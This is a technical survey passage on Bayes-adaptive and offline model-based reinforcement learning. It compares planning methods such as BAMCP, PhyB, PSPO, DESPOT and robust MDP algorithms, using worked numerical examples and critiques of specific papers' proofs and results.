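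To measure what each part contributes, they added the parts one at a time to an existing method that weights all models equally and already has a penalty. The baseline averaged 65.2 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. Belief updating raised this to 71.1, and search raised it to 74.5 but took about ten times as much training time. Taking the penalty away lowered the average, but the effect varied between datasets:

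| Robot and data | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 36.2 | 38.8 |
| Hopper, random policy | 31.6 | 7.4 |
| Walker2d, random policy | 21.6 | 21.5 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 75.8 | 60.8 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 96.7 | 104.4 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 74.7 | 57.0 |

Both BA-MCTS and NEUBAY did better with a penalty on the random Hopper data. On the half-trained Hopper data, the penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score but slightly lowered BA-MCTS's. So whether a penalty helps depends on both the data and the rest of the algorithm. Rollout length may partly explain the difference, because BA-MCTS simulates at most 47 steps at a time and so relies more on its value estimates than NEUBAY does.

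In the main comparison, which used different code and the value-based penalty, BA-MCTS averaged 80.3. Chen and colleagues call this the best result among 20 methods, but Ni and colleagues list four penalised methods with higher averages, from 80.9 to 83.6. Small differences between papers are not reliable, however. MOBILE, a rival method, averaged 76.5 when Chen and colleagues ran it and 80.0 in Ni and colleagues' table.

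They also tested the planner on a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The simulator was a neural network trained on data from a real tokamak in San Diego. The agent had to make the plasma's temperature, rotation and a measure of its pressure follow given paths. Returns were negative tracking errors, so values closer to zero are better. The baseline averaged −71.0, belief updating raised this to −28.0, and adding search raised it to −20.6. Outcomes in this problem are highly random, and most of the gain came from belief updating. The benefit of search is less certain because each method had only three training runs, with large differences between runs.

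### Building pessimism into the belief

A planner can also shift the belief towards models that predict low values. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this with a method called PhyB. For each state and action, PhyB takes the future values q that ten models predict, keeps the five lowest, and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/λ), so a smaller λ means more pessimism. For example, if three models predict values of 4, 5 and 6 and λ is 1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted average is 4.42, compared with an unweighted average of 5.

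PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets, and the next best method averaged 88.2. Six of these datasets have high scores and do not appear in the other comparisons. On the 12 that Chen and colleagues also used, PhyB averaged 81.7, close to BA-MCTS's 80.3. Choosing a single model from the pessimistic five, instead of using a weighted average, lowered the score on all 12 datasets tested, by about 11 points on average.

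Less pessimism worked better on three datasets that combined expert data with data from a half-trained policy. On these, keeping eight of the ten models gave higher scores than the more pessimistic choice of keeping four. For HalfCheetah, the scores were 111.2 and 95.5. Lin and colleagues find that stronger pessimism is more useful when the data are poor.

They describe PhyB's value as a strict lower bound on the real return if the true model is certain to be in the ensemble. This condition is demanding, because a neural network trained on limited data will rarely match the environment exactly. Even when it holds, their theorem allows the estimate to exceed the real return by up to

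λγ ln k / (1 − γ),

where k is the number of models kept. With their settings of λ = 0.33 and k = 5, this is about 4.8 at γ = 0.9 and 53 at γ = 0.99. The excess arises because an average of several models is higher than the lowest of them. In the example with three models, if the true value is 4, the estimate of 4.42 is too high. In a test on HalfCheetah, the estimate did stay below the real return throughout training.

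PhyB's policy depends only on the current state, so it is conservative in the same sense as MCBRL: it ignores the benefit of future learning. PhyB is also pessimistic about the model.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the pessimistic weights and presents its method, PSPO, as free of pessimism. Ordinary Bayesian updating weights models by how well they predict observations, whereas PSPO gives more weight to models whose predictions are consistent with its current value estimates. To stop the policy from exploiting errors in the models, PSPO penalizes it for moving away from a reference policy and limits how much it can change in each update. PSPO therefore still restricts the agent, but through the policy instead of the value estimates.

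PSPO also draws a new model at every simulated step, and its policy has no memory. For any set of weights, its value estimate is therefore the policy's value in the weighted mean model. This can be above or below the policy's average value over the separate models.

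## Searching the tree of future beliefs

The bounds from sampled models assume either that the agent will learn nothing more or that it already knows the true model. A planner can instead work out what the agent might see and believe over the next few steps, and use one of these bounds only for the value of later steps.

### Backing bounds up to the root

As before, the current state and belief form the root of a tree, with a branch for every combination of action, reward and next state. At some depth the planner stops and puts an upper bound U and a lower bound L at each leaf. It then works back to the root:

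U(s, ξ, a) = R(s, a, ξ) + γ Σ P(r, s′ | s, a, ξ) U(s′, ξ′),

where U(s′, ξ′) is the highest upper bound of any action at the next node. The same equation with L in place of U gives the lower bounds. If the two bounds at every leaf are at most G apart, then after k steps of search the bounds at the root are at most γᵏG apart.

According to Dimitrakakis, the search can stop once one action's lower bound at the root is at least as high as every other action's upper bound, because that action is then certainly optimal.

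In the two-world example, let the lower bound at a leaf be the value of the best memoryless policy, which is the larger of 5 and 10p, and let the upper bound be 5 + 5p. At p = 0.3 the search gives:

| Steps of search | Safe, lower | Safe, upper | Risky, lower | Risky, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.35 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 6.035 | 6.215 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 6.035 | 6.09 | 6.15 | 6.15 |

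One step of search gives the exact value of the risky action, because that action leads to p = 1 or p = 0, where both leaf bounds are exact. The safe action leaves the belief at 0.3, so its upper bound falls slowly. After three steps the bound is below 6.15, which proves that the risky action is better. These upper bounds equal the earlier delayed-information bounds, because in both cases the agent makes a fixed number of choices before it learns the model.

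Good leaf bounds save a lot of searching. If the only bounds available at the leaves are 0 and 10, which hold for every value, the planner needs 43 steps to prove the same thing.

An agent may have to act before the proof is complete, and its choice can then depend on which bound it follows. With lower bounds at the leaves, the agent takes the risky action after one step of search, whereas without search it would play safe forever. With upper bounds, it still prefers the safe action after one or two steps.

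Lower bounds can also lead to the wrong action if the search is too short. Suppose the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 per step, or walk for one step without reward to a room where it can choose between the safe and the risky action. Staying is worth 5, and walking is worth 0.9 × 6.15, or about 5.54. A one-step search values the room at 5, the best a memoryless policy can do there, so it values walking at only 4.5 and the agent stays. A two-step search includes the first try of the risky action, and the agent correctly walks to the room.

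### What a full search costs

The simplest search expands every branch to the same depth. In the paper on stochastic branch and bound, Dimitrakakis calculates how many leaves this takes. Let φ be the number of branches at each node, counting actions and outcomes together, and let β = 1/(1 − γ) be the highest possible return. To lose at most ε by choosing the action with the highest lower bound, the planner has to evaluate up to about

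φ^(1 + log_γ(ε/β))

leaves. With eight branches per node and γ = 0.9, halving ε adds between six and seven levels to the tree and multiplies the cost by about 870,000. In a draft of the same paper, Dimitrakakis notes that the cost grows faster than 1/ε² as soon as γ exceeds 1/√φ, which is only 0.35 here.

If the planner has to estimate the leaf bounds by sampling, Dimitrakakis allows half of ε for the limited depth and half for sampling error, and concludes that sampling mainly adds a logarithmic factor. This is correct for growth rates. But searching to a tolerance of ε/2 instead of ε already increases the computation by the factor of 870,000, so a less even split would need much less computation in this example. The stated number of samples per leaf is also slightly too small, because it makes the proof's upper bound on the probability of an error equal to 1, which holds for any probability.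 Taking more samples fixes this without changing the growth rate.

Dimitrakakis also suggests a way to search less deeply. As observations accumulate, each new one changes the mean model less, so a policy planned at step k stays reasonable for some time afterwards. For a problem with T steps and no discounting, this reduces the possible error after searching k steps from T − k to

T − k(1 + ln(T/k)).

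If the planner searches 50 of 100 steps, the error falls from 50 to about 15. This estimate assumes that every step adds evidence about the same unknown quantity. But in an MDP, each observation concerns only one action in one state, and in the two-world example, a single observation can change the belief completely.

### Expanding the most promising leaf

Branch and bound avoids a full search by deepening the tree only where that could change the decision. Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczyński developed a stochastic version in 1998 for optimisation problems in which the bounds are random estimates. The planner samples the upper bound once more at every leaf, updates each leaf's average, expands the leaf with the highest average, and repeats.

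Dimitrakakis compared several rules for choosing which leaf to expand on two-armed bandits with a discount factor of 0.9999, averaging results over 1,000 runs of 20,000 pulls each. Expanding the leaf with the highest lower bound gave no improvement after the first expansion, because the lower bounds did not change after that. Expanding the oldest leaf was consistently better than expanding a random one.

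The two-world example shows that upper bounds can misdirect the search too. In the later paper's pseudocode, the planner compares the leaves' upper bounds without allowing for their depth or the probability of reaching them. The leaf after a successful risky action has a bound of 10, and so does every leaf below it. The leaf after a safe action has a bound of 6.5. The planner would therefore expand the good-world branch forever and never examine the safe action, even though the good-world branch's value is already certain. In the earlier paper, the planner discounts each bound by the leaf's depth, but it would still expand 31 nodes in the good-world branch before examining the safe action. The theorems concern the values of whole branches from the root, so the pseudocode probably leaves out a step.

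Dimitrakakis's second algorithm avoids this problem. It propagates the upper bounds back to the root, then walks down the tree, taking the action with the highest upper bound at each node and sampling the outcome according to its probability, until it reaches a leaf, which it expands. In the two-world example, the planner expands the root, then the node after one safe action, then the node after two safe actions, which completes the proof.

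### How long a poor branch survives

The search can take longer when unlucky samples make the optimal branch look poor, or when a suboptimal branch keeps looking good. Dimitrakakis gives a bound for each delay, but one of the proofs contains an error.

Lemma 3 in the paper concerns the optimal branch. Let N be the number of samples, each between 0 and β, that the planner needs before their average rises above the true mean minus Δ. The lemma states that

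E[N] < 1 + β²/Δ² and P(N > n) ≤ exp(−2n²Δ²/β²).

The proof multiplies the probabilities that the average is too low after one sample, after two, and so on up to n. That is valid only for independent events. Here each average includes all the earlier samples, so an average that is too low after four samples is likely to be too low after five.

The second inequality fails for a fair coin. Let heads count as 1 and tails as 0, with Δ = 0.4, so that the average has to exceed 0.1. A single head in the first five flips is enough, so N is greater than 5 only if all five are tails, which has probability 1/32, or about 3%. The lemma's upper bound on this probability is exp(−8), or about 0.03%.

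The first inequality survives. If N is greater than n, then the average after n samples is too low, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that single event:

P(N > n) ≤ exp(−2nΔ²/β²).

For the coin this gives 20%, which is a valid limit. Summing these probabilities over all n gives an expected N of at most 1 + β²/(2Δ²), which is lower than the lemma's bound. So the expected delay is as short as Dimitrakakis concludes, but long delays are much more likely than the squared exponent would imply.

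The result for suboptimal branches, Lemma 4, is correct but weak. If a branch is worth Δ less than the best one, the planner may have to expand it to a depth of

k₀ = log_γ(Δ/β),

because until then the leaf bounds could hide the difference. After that, the probability that the planner is still expanding the branch at depth k falls like exp(−2(k − k₀)Δ²/β²). In the two-world example at p = 0.3, the safe action is 0.115 worse than the risky one. This puts k₀ at 43, the same depth as with leaf bounds of 0 and 10, since the lemma relies only on the range of possible returns. Beyond that depth, the probability takes another 3,800 levels or so to fall by a factor of e.

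The slow decline comes from a worst case in which only one leaf of the branch has any probability, so each new depth starts again with a single new sample. The second algorithm therefore reuses the samples it took higher up. At depth k it averages the upper bounds from depth k/2 downwards, leaving out the earliest because they are the most inflated. The limit on the probability then falls with the square of k − k₀ and no longer depends on Δ. The planner still has to reach k₀ first. With γ = 0.9, the limit is uninformative for the first ten levels after k₀ but is below 0.0001 by the fifteenth.

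### Sampling fewer branches

Many methods make the tree narrower. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, draws a fixed number M of outcomes for each action instead of listing them all, so the size of the tree no longer depends on the number of states. A search T steps deep with A actions still takes on the order of (A·M)ᵀ simulated steps.

In 2005, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to beliefs in a method called Bayesian sparse sampling. At each node the planner chooses an action by Thompson sampling, then draws the outcome and moves to the updated belief. It tries actions more often if they are optimal in many plausible models, so the tree grows unevenly. BFS3, a later method by Asmuth and Littman, keeps upper and lower bounds at every node. The planner takes the action with the highest upper bound and follows the outcome whose bounds are furthest apart. In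 the two-world example, this rule would never search the good world, because the bounds already agree there.

Deep sparse sampling, the method of Grover and colleagues, branches over policies instead of single actions. The planner works as follows:

1. Draw N models from the belief at the current node and find a good policy for each.
2. Simulate each policy for K steps, M times, updating the belief at every step.
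3. Repeat from step 1 at each belief reached, until the planned number of stages is complete.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average return.

This takes about (N·M)^(T/K) simulations. On the five-state chain, one version of the method did best with N = 4, M = 4, K = 5 and two stages, which comes to 256 simulations. Ordinary sparse sampling to the same depth of ten, with two actions and M = 4, would need about a billion steps.

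The simulated agent cannot change its policy for K steps, even if it learns something immediately. In the two-world example, the candidate policies are to always take the safe action or always take the risky one. At p = 0.3, taking the risky action for K steps and then adapting is worth 3 + 3.5 × 0.9ᴷ. This is 6.15 for K = 1, 5.07 for K = 5 and 4.86 for K = 6. The planner chooses the safe action when K is 6 or more.

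Grover and colleagues prove that their method is near-optimal with high probability if the belief settles at a steady rate as the search goes deeper and the agent does not give high probability to two very different models at once. Their bound on the loss includes the term 2γᴷ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this term is more than 10, the highest possible return, unless K is at least 7. So for every K that leads to the right choice in the two-world example, the bound is too loose to rule out any possible loss.

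### BAMCP and root sampling

All these methods update the belief inside the tree. Each update takes little computation when the belief consists of simple counts, but otherwise it can be a hard statistical problem. Guez, Silver and Dayan avoid these updates in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Their algorithm, BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), uses Bayes' rule only at the root.

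Each simulation starts by drawing one model from the current belief, and that model determines every outcome until the simulation ends. At each node in the tree, the planner takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln N / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a at this node, N is the number of visits to the node and N(a) is the number of times the planner took a there. The second term makes the planner return now and then to actions it has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds one node and completes the run with a simple default policy. It then updates the averages along the path.

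The beliefs in the tree are correct even though the planner never calculates them. Suppose a machine pays 90% of the time in model A and 10% of the time in model B, and the agent considers the models equally likely. On average, out of 1,000 simulations that play the machine, 500 use model A, and the machine pays in 450 of these. The other 500 use model B, and the machine pays in 50 of these. So 500 simulations reach the node "the machine paid", and 90% of them use model A, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. If they all play again, the machine pays in 450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 410 of them, or 82%, which is the probability of a payout under the updated belief.

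Guez and colleagues prove by induction that BAMCP's simulated histories have the same probabilities as if the planner had updated the belief at every node. This works because a simulation reaches a node only if it produced the outcomes leading there. The proof answers a footnote in which Grover and colleagues object that BAMCP draws later outcomes from the belief at the root when it should use the updated belief. Drawing them from the root belief would give a 50% chance of a second payment in the example.

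The proof requires that the choice of action in a simulation does not depend on the model drawn for that simulation. Suppose the planner in the two-world example took the risky action only in simulations where the good world was drawn. Every simulated risky action would then be rewarded, and the average return would again equal the full-information bound of 6.5.

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, apart from a small error from cutting off distant rewards. They do not bound the error after a given number of simulations, and they point out that BAMCP can take a long time to find a good policy in a generally poor part of the tree. BAMCP's estimate is also neither an upper nor a lower bound, so it does not show how far the planner is from the optimum.

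BAMCP's convergence was tested on a problem close to the two-world example, with a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and a second arm that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability. BAMCP was slow to find the right choice when the arms were nearly equal in value. In one case, with γ = 0.95, the second arm was worth 10.088 and the safe arm 10.084, so choosing the wrong arm would lose only 0.004.

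Two further ideas make the method fast. The planner samples only the parts of a model that a simulation uses, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It also learns its default policy from the agent's real experience. Together with root sampling, these ideas let BAMCP plan on an infinite grid in which each row and column had its own unknown tendency to contain rewards. A planner cannot sample or solve a complete model of an infinite grid, so it cannot compute the bounds from sampled models there.

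### Sharing bounds between beliefs

A search tree doesn't reuse the work done at one node for similar beliefs at other nodes. HSVI and SARSOP, the POMDP solvers from the discussion of convexity, do reuse it through the lines and points they store. Krale and colleagues explain that both solvers search for beliefs similar to those an optimal policy would reach, since accuracy at other beliefs hardly matters.

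According to *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), HSVI stops when the bounds at the initial belief are at most ε apart. In the two-world example, three updates at p = 0.3 give the exact value there, 6.15. The chord from p = 0 to this point also lowers the upper bound at p = 0.15 from 5.75 to about 5.58, although the solver has made no updates at that belief. The true value there is about 5.33.

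These solvers need a finite list of hidden states, with every probability given explicitly, so they suit an unknown environment only if the agent has a short list of candidate models. DESPOT (Somani et al., 2013) needs only a simulator. It fixes a set of random scenarios and builds a tree from the outcomes that occur in them. Upper and lower bounds at each node direct the search to the most promising parts of the tree, as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) describes. With enough time, DESPOT finds an optimal action with high probability. Because it relies on random samples, it can choose different actions for the same history, so the method in the 2026 paper stores the action chosen for each history and reuses it.

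### Ignoring actions with a low upper bound

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, including BAMCP, converges only if it eventually tries every action at every node. Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell remove this requirement in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds*. Their planner uses the foresight method described earlier to estimate an upper bound on an action's value from sampled futures, and adds the action to the tree only if that bound is higher than the node's current value.

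The search provably finds an optimal action at the root, even if large parts of the tree are never explored. If the planner had left out every optimal action, its estimate of the node's value would settle below the optimum, while the bounds for those actions would settle at or above it, so the planner would add one of them.

In the two-world example at p = 0.3, the plain full-information bound for the safe action is 6.35, so the planner would have to add it to the tree. With the penalty based on 5 + 5p, the bound falls to 6.035. This is below 6.15, so the planner can ignore the safe action from the start and avoid two steps of search.

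Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a problem in which a ride-hailing driver works for ten hours and decides every 15 minutes which trip to accept or where to wait. They used data from 7,056 taxi trips taken in New Jersey in one day. With five options per decision, standard tree search reached its final choice after 65,511 iterations. The new method reached the same choice after 2,795 iterations and added only three of the five options at the root. Each iteration took almost six times as long, so the total computing time was about 25% of the standard method's. The paper says 27% because it mistakenly uses 60,511 iterations for the standard method. With 10 or 15 options, standard search was too slow for a comparison. These tests used no penalty, and the driver knew the probabilities of future trips. With an unknown model, the planner would also have to track beliefs when it solves each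 sampled future.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it samples | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic branch and bound | Models, at the leaves | Limits on the time spent on poor branches | A new sample at every leaf in each round |
| Deep sparse sampling | Policies | Near-optimal under two assumptions | (N·M)^(T/K) simulations |
| BAMCP | One model per simulation | Bayes-optimal in the limit | Many simulations |
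| HSVI and SARSOP | Beliefs the agent may reach | A known gap at the initial belief | Explicit model, finitely many hidden states |
| DESPOT | Scenarios | Optimal action with high probability, given enough time | Bounds at every node |
| Tree search with dual bounds | Complete futures | Optimal in the limit without a full tree | An optimisation for each new action considered |

Grover and colleagues compared several of these methods over 100 runs per problem. SBOSS is the version of BOSS that adapts how many models it samples. The deep sparse sampling results are for the version that solves each sampled model exactly. The table shows average total rewards and, in brackets, computing time per run in seconds. The last column gives BAMCP's scores from the 2012 paper.

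| Problem | Deep sparse sampling | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BAMCP in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 370 (3) | 268 (1) | 341 (6) | 351 (0.01) | – |
| Double loop | 381 (2) | 309 (1) | 368 (2) | 371 (0.01) | 388 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 79 (6) | 74 (172) | 45 (54) | 48 (0.3) | 73 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 51 (142) | 37 (316) | 9 (over 2,000) | 13 (301) | 33 |
| Maze | 945 (1,532) | 738 (1,789) | 225 (3,559) | 513 (3,696) | 965 |

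Deep sparse sampling had the highest score on every problem. It also beat BAMCP's 2012 scores on the two grids, but those scores are slightly higher than its own on the double loop and in the maze, so the ranking there depends on which experiment is more representative. Grover and colleagues say they used the same configuration as in 2012, but they chose each method's settings in ten separate runs. The 2012 paper instead reports the best settings for the rival methods and, for BAMCP, the largest number of simulations that fitted the time limit. Grover and colleagues also found that BAMCP did worse with a million simulations than with 100,000, which is surprising for a method that converges to the optimum.

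BFS3's low score in the maze shows a weakness of searching with bounds. The agent gets no reward until it has collected flags and reached a goal many steps away. Guez and colleagues explain that all upper bounds stay too high until the tree reaches that depth, even if one simulation solves the maze. BAMCP averages the returns from its simulations, so after a single success it immediately runs more simulations along that path. In the 2012 test, however, BFS3 used one constant for all its upper bounds and 0 for all its lower bounds. In the two-world example, constant bounds raised the necessary depth from 3 to 43, so bounds from sampled models might have helped in the maze too.

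Recent work still uses BAMCP as the standard baseline. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapt it to tasks defined by a logical formula, such as visiting one place before another while avoiding a third. Their planner tracks progress on the task and ends a simulation with a value of 0 as soon as success becomes impossible, which is in effect an exact bound at that node. Their version clearly outperformed BAMCP on such tasks.

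*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more critical of BAMCP. On navigation problems where discovering something in one place gives information about others, BAMCP's path cost was about twice that of D*, a route planner that revises its path when it meets an obstacle. The paper attributes this to BAMCP's assumption that the effects of different actions are independent. But that assumption comes from the prior rather than the algorithm, since the infinite grid used to test BAMCP in 2012 had rows and columns that also linked many places.

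*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) reports that, on a POMDP with 625 actions, a planner built for parallel hardware beat POMCP, from which BAMCP took root sampling, and a parallel version of DESPOT. The new planner led at every time limit from 0.01 to 1 second per step. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) compares planners that compute a whole policy in advance with planners that search during each step, including DESPOT with three seconds per step. It describes SARSOP as the usual reference for small and moderate problems, and notes that SARSOP was the only method tested that needed an explicit model.

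### When a bound is enough

One step of search with good leaf bounds is sometimes enough to identify the best action. The next table shows how many steps the two-world planner needs at different beliefs, using the same leaf bounds as before. The advantage is the difference in value between the two first actions if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Belief p | Best first action | Advantage | Steps needed to prove it |
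|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Safe | 0.225 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Risky | 0.005 | 22 |
| 0.2 | Risky | 0.06 | 5 |
| 0.3 | Risky | 0.115 | 3 |
| 0.6 | Risky | 0.28 | 1 |

The search takes longest when the choice of action has the least effect on value. At p = 0.1, an agent that never tries the risky action loses only 0.05 in total. A planner that accepts a gap of 0.25 between its upper and lower bounds can stop after five steps instead of 22.

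Search helps more when an action looks good only because the bound leaves out what the agent loses while learning. In the earlier example of the room with 100 actions, that omission made the agent enter when it should have stayed outside. If the planner searches one step for entering and six for trying actions, the upper bound for entering falls from 9 to about 4.92, below the 5 that staying outside guarantees. The bound is still more than five times the true value of 0.9, but it is low enough that the agent correctly stays outside.

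How much computation that search takes depends on how the planner represents the problem. All untried actions in the room are equivalent, so a planner that groups them together has to follow only one of them at each step. Otherwise, it has to consider 100⁶, or a trillion, sequences.

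## Robust control: protecting against the worst plausible model

MCBRL and most offline penalties still aim for a high average over the plausible models. A robust agent instead wants the best possible result in the worst of them. It starts from an ambiguity set M, the set of models it wants protection against, and solves

max over π of [ min over μ in M of V(π, μ) ].

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such an agent as risk neutral but ambiguity averse. The agent averages over random outcomes within each model, but assumes that the worst plausible model is the true one.

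If M contains both worlds in the two-world example, always playing safe guarantees 5, while trying the risky action once and then adapting earns 10 in the good world but only 4.5 in the bad one. The robust agent therefore plays safe at every p, because its objective does not depend on p.

### Choosing the worst case separately for each state

The robust problem is much harder than solving each model separately, because one policy has to do well in all of them. When the set of models is defined by constraints rather than a short list, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to randomise and remember the past. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that approximating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is also NP-hard.

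The usual remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular. Imagine an adversary who picks the transition probabilities. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary picks them separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts any other. The best robust value then satisfies a modified Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of min over P in M(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

where M(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions for that action. The adversary never has to accept a better outcome for the agent in one state to get a worse one in another. The planner can therefore work backwards as in an ordinary MDP, with one extra minimisation per action.

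The weaker assumption of s-rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately for each state, but its choices for different actions within a state may depend on each other. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent still has an optimal stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, and the robust value still satisfies a Bellman-type equation. The same work also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that ensures these properties.

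The price is that the adversary can combine pieces of different models into one that the agent knows to be impossible. Suppose there are two levers, of which one always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The agent does not know which is which, and it can also take a safe action that pays 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the value it can guarantee depends on what the adversary may do:

| The adversary can | Best policy | Guaranteed expected value |
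|---|---|---|
| Set each lever's reward separately | Always safe | 4 |
| Swap the levers before every step | Pull a random lever each time | 5 |
| Arrange the levers once, at the start | Pull a random lever, then keep it or switch | 9.5 |

In the first row, the adversary makes both levers give no reward, which contradicts what the agent knows. In the second, there is always one lever that gives a reward, but past rewards don't help the agent predict the next one. Learning is useful only in the third row.

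*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position separately, even though some of those positions could never occur in the same game. The effect is similar in the two-world example if the world can change at every step. The worst-case value of trying the risky action and repeating it after a success then falls from 4.5 to 1, because the action may give a reward once and never again.

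### The least favourable belief

When the true model is one of a finite list and stays fixed, robust planning has a direct link to the Bayes-optimal value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove it for finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a finite horizon. In the notation used here,

max over π of min over μ of V(π, μ)

= max over π of min over ξ of V(π, ξ)

= min over ξ of max over π of V(π, ξ)

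= min over ξ of V∗(ξ).

The first equality holds because the average value over models is never below the value in the worst model, and a belief can put all its weight on that model. The second is the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, which applies because a policy's value is linear in the belief and linear in the probabilities with which an agent mixes deterministic policies. The last equality is the definition of V∗.

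The best guaranteed value is therefore the minimum of the convex curve V∗, and a belief at which V∗ reaches this minimum is called least favourable. A robust policy is Bayes-optimal for such a belief. In the two-world example, the minimum is 5, and every p from 0 to 1/11 is least favourable. The theorem does not cover this example's unknown rewards and infinite horizon, but the equality still holds.

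The converse can fail, since a policy may be Bayes-optimal for a least favourable belief without being robust. At p = 1/11, playing safe and trying the risky action are equally good on average, but only playing safe guarantees 5. In the lever problem, the least favourable belief gives each arrangement a probability of 1/2. Pulling the left lever first is Bayes-optimal for this belief but guarantees only 9, and the agent has to toss a coin to guarantee 9.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the equality generally fails for agents that cannot randomise, and the lever problem is a simple case where it does. They leave open whether the equality holds for infinite families of priors such as the Dirichlet.

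Worst-case return can also be a poor objective. If M includes a third world in which every reward is 0, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the robust agent has no reason to prefer any of them. For this reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues minimise worst-case regret instead. No policy has any regret in a world without rewards, so adding that world doesn't affect the choice of policy. In the two-world example, the agent that minimises worst-case regret tries the risky action with probability 10/11, whereas the agent that maximises worst-case return never tries it.

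### Algorithms for finding it

Kleine Buening and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the belief with the highest regret and a policy to match. The cutting-plane algorithm handles a finite list of models and repeats these steps:

1. Take a belief near the centre of the region that could still contain the answer.
2. Compute the Bayes-optimal policy for that belief and its regret in each model.
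3. Discard every belief at which this policy would have lower average regret.

Step 3 is safe because the best policy for a discarded belief has at most the regret of the current one. In the two-world example, the algorithm starts at p = 0.5, where trying the risky action is optimal. That policy has regret only in the bad world, so the algorithm discards every belief above 0.5. It does the same at 0.25 and 0.125. At 0.0625, playing safe is optimal and has regret only in the good world, so the algorithm discards every belief below 0.0625. These four cuts leave the interval from 0.0625 to 0.125, which contains the answer, 1/11.

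With more models, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability, which leaves at most about 0.03% after 20 cuts. But every cut requires a Bayes-optimal policy, so the method suits only short horizons or very small problems.

The other algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, does not need exact solutions. It samples models from the current prior, adjusts the policy slightly to reduce the average regret, then adjusts the prior slightly to increase it. If there are finitely many models and the policy has separate parameters for every history, the algorithm provably approaches a point where small adjustments to the policy no longer help, though this may not be the best policy. The bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as T¹⁰ for a horizon of T. There is no guarantee for Dirichlet priors.

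In their experiments with two arms, yes-or-no rewards and γ = 0.9, the worst prior was approximately a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution for each arm, which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. This suggests that the worst prior is not simply the most spread-out one. Regret was highest when the agent could not tell the arms apart in advance. The worst prior also changed with the number of arms and the discount factor, so no single prior is the cautious choice for all problems.

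For five random sets of 16 models, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. It was designed to do this, so the result mainly confirms that the cutting-plane algorithm works. The harder test used unknown MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a policy by gradient descent-ascent and evaluated it under six priors, including one concentrated on the familiar five-state chain. The trained policy was the most robust of three policies over all six priors, although the theory does not guarantee this.

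### Between the average and the worst case

An agent may want some protection against bad models without preparing for those it considers very unlikely. One option is to maximise a percentile of expected return, which risk managers call value at risk. For a risk level δ, the agent looks for the policy whose expected return meets the highest possible threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability comes from the agent's belief about which model is true, while the expected return averages over chance within each model.

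A percentile does not depend on how bad the remaining models are. At p = 0.3 and δ = 0.75, the agent needs a good return with a probability of only 0.25, so it considers only the good world. It takes the risky action and, under this objective, has no reason to stop even after the action fails.

Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging over the worst fraction α of the belief. At α = 1, the agent maximises the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it maximises the worst case. At p = 0.3, the bad world has a probability of 0.7. If α is larger than that, the worst fraction contains the whole bad world and a share α − 0.7 of the good one, so trying the risky action is worth

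[ 0.7 × 4.5 + (α − 0.7) × 10 ] / α.

This exceeds 5 only if α is greater than 0.77, so even an agent that leaves out only the most favourable quarter of its belief chooses the safe action.

Optimising this criterion also means finding a least favourable belief, but within a smaller set. Averaging over the worst fraction α gives the same result as letting an adversary multiply each model's probability by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still sum to 1. The agent's best value is then the minimum of V∗ over that set.

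| α | Lowest p the adversary can choose | Best value | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6.15 | Risky |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 5.72 | Risky |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 5.19 | Risky |
| 0.77 | 0.091 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | Safe |

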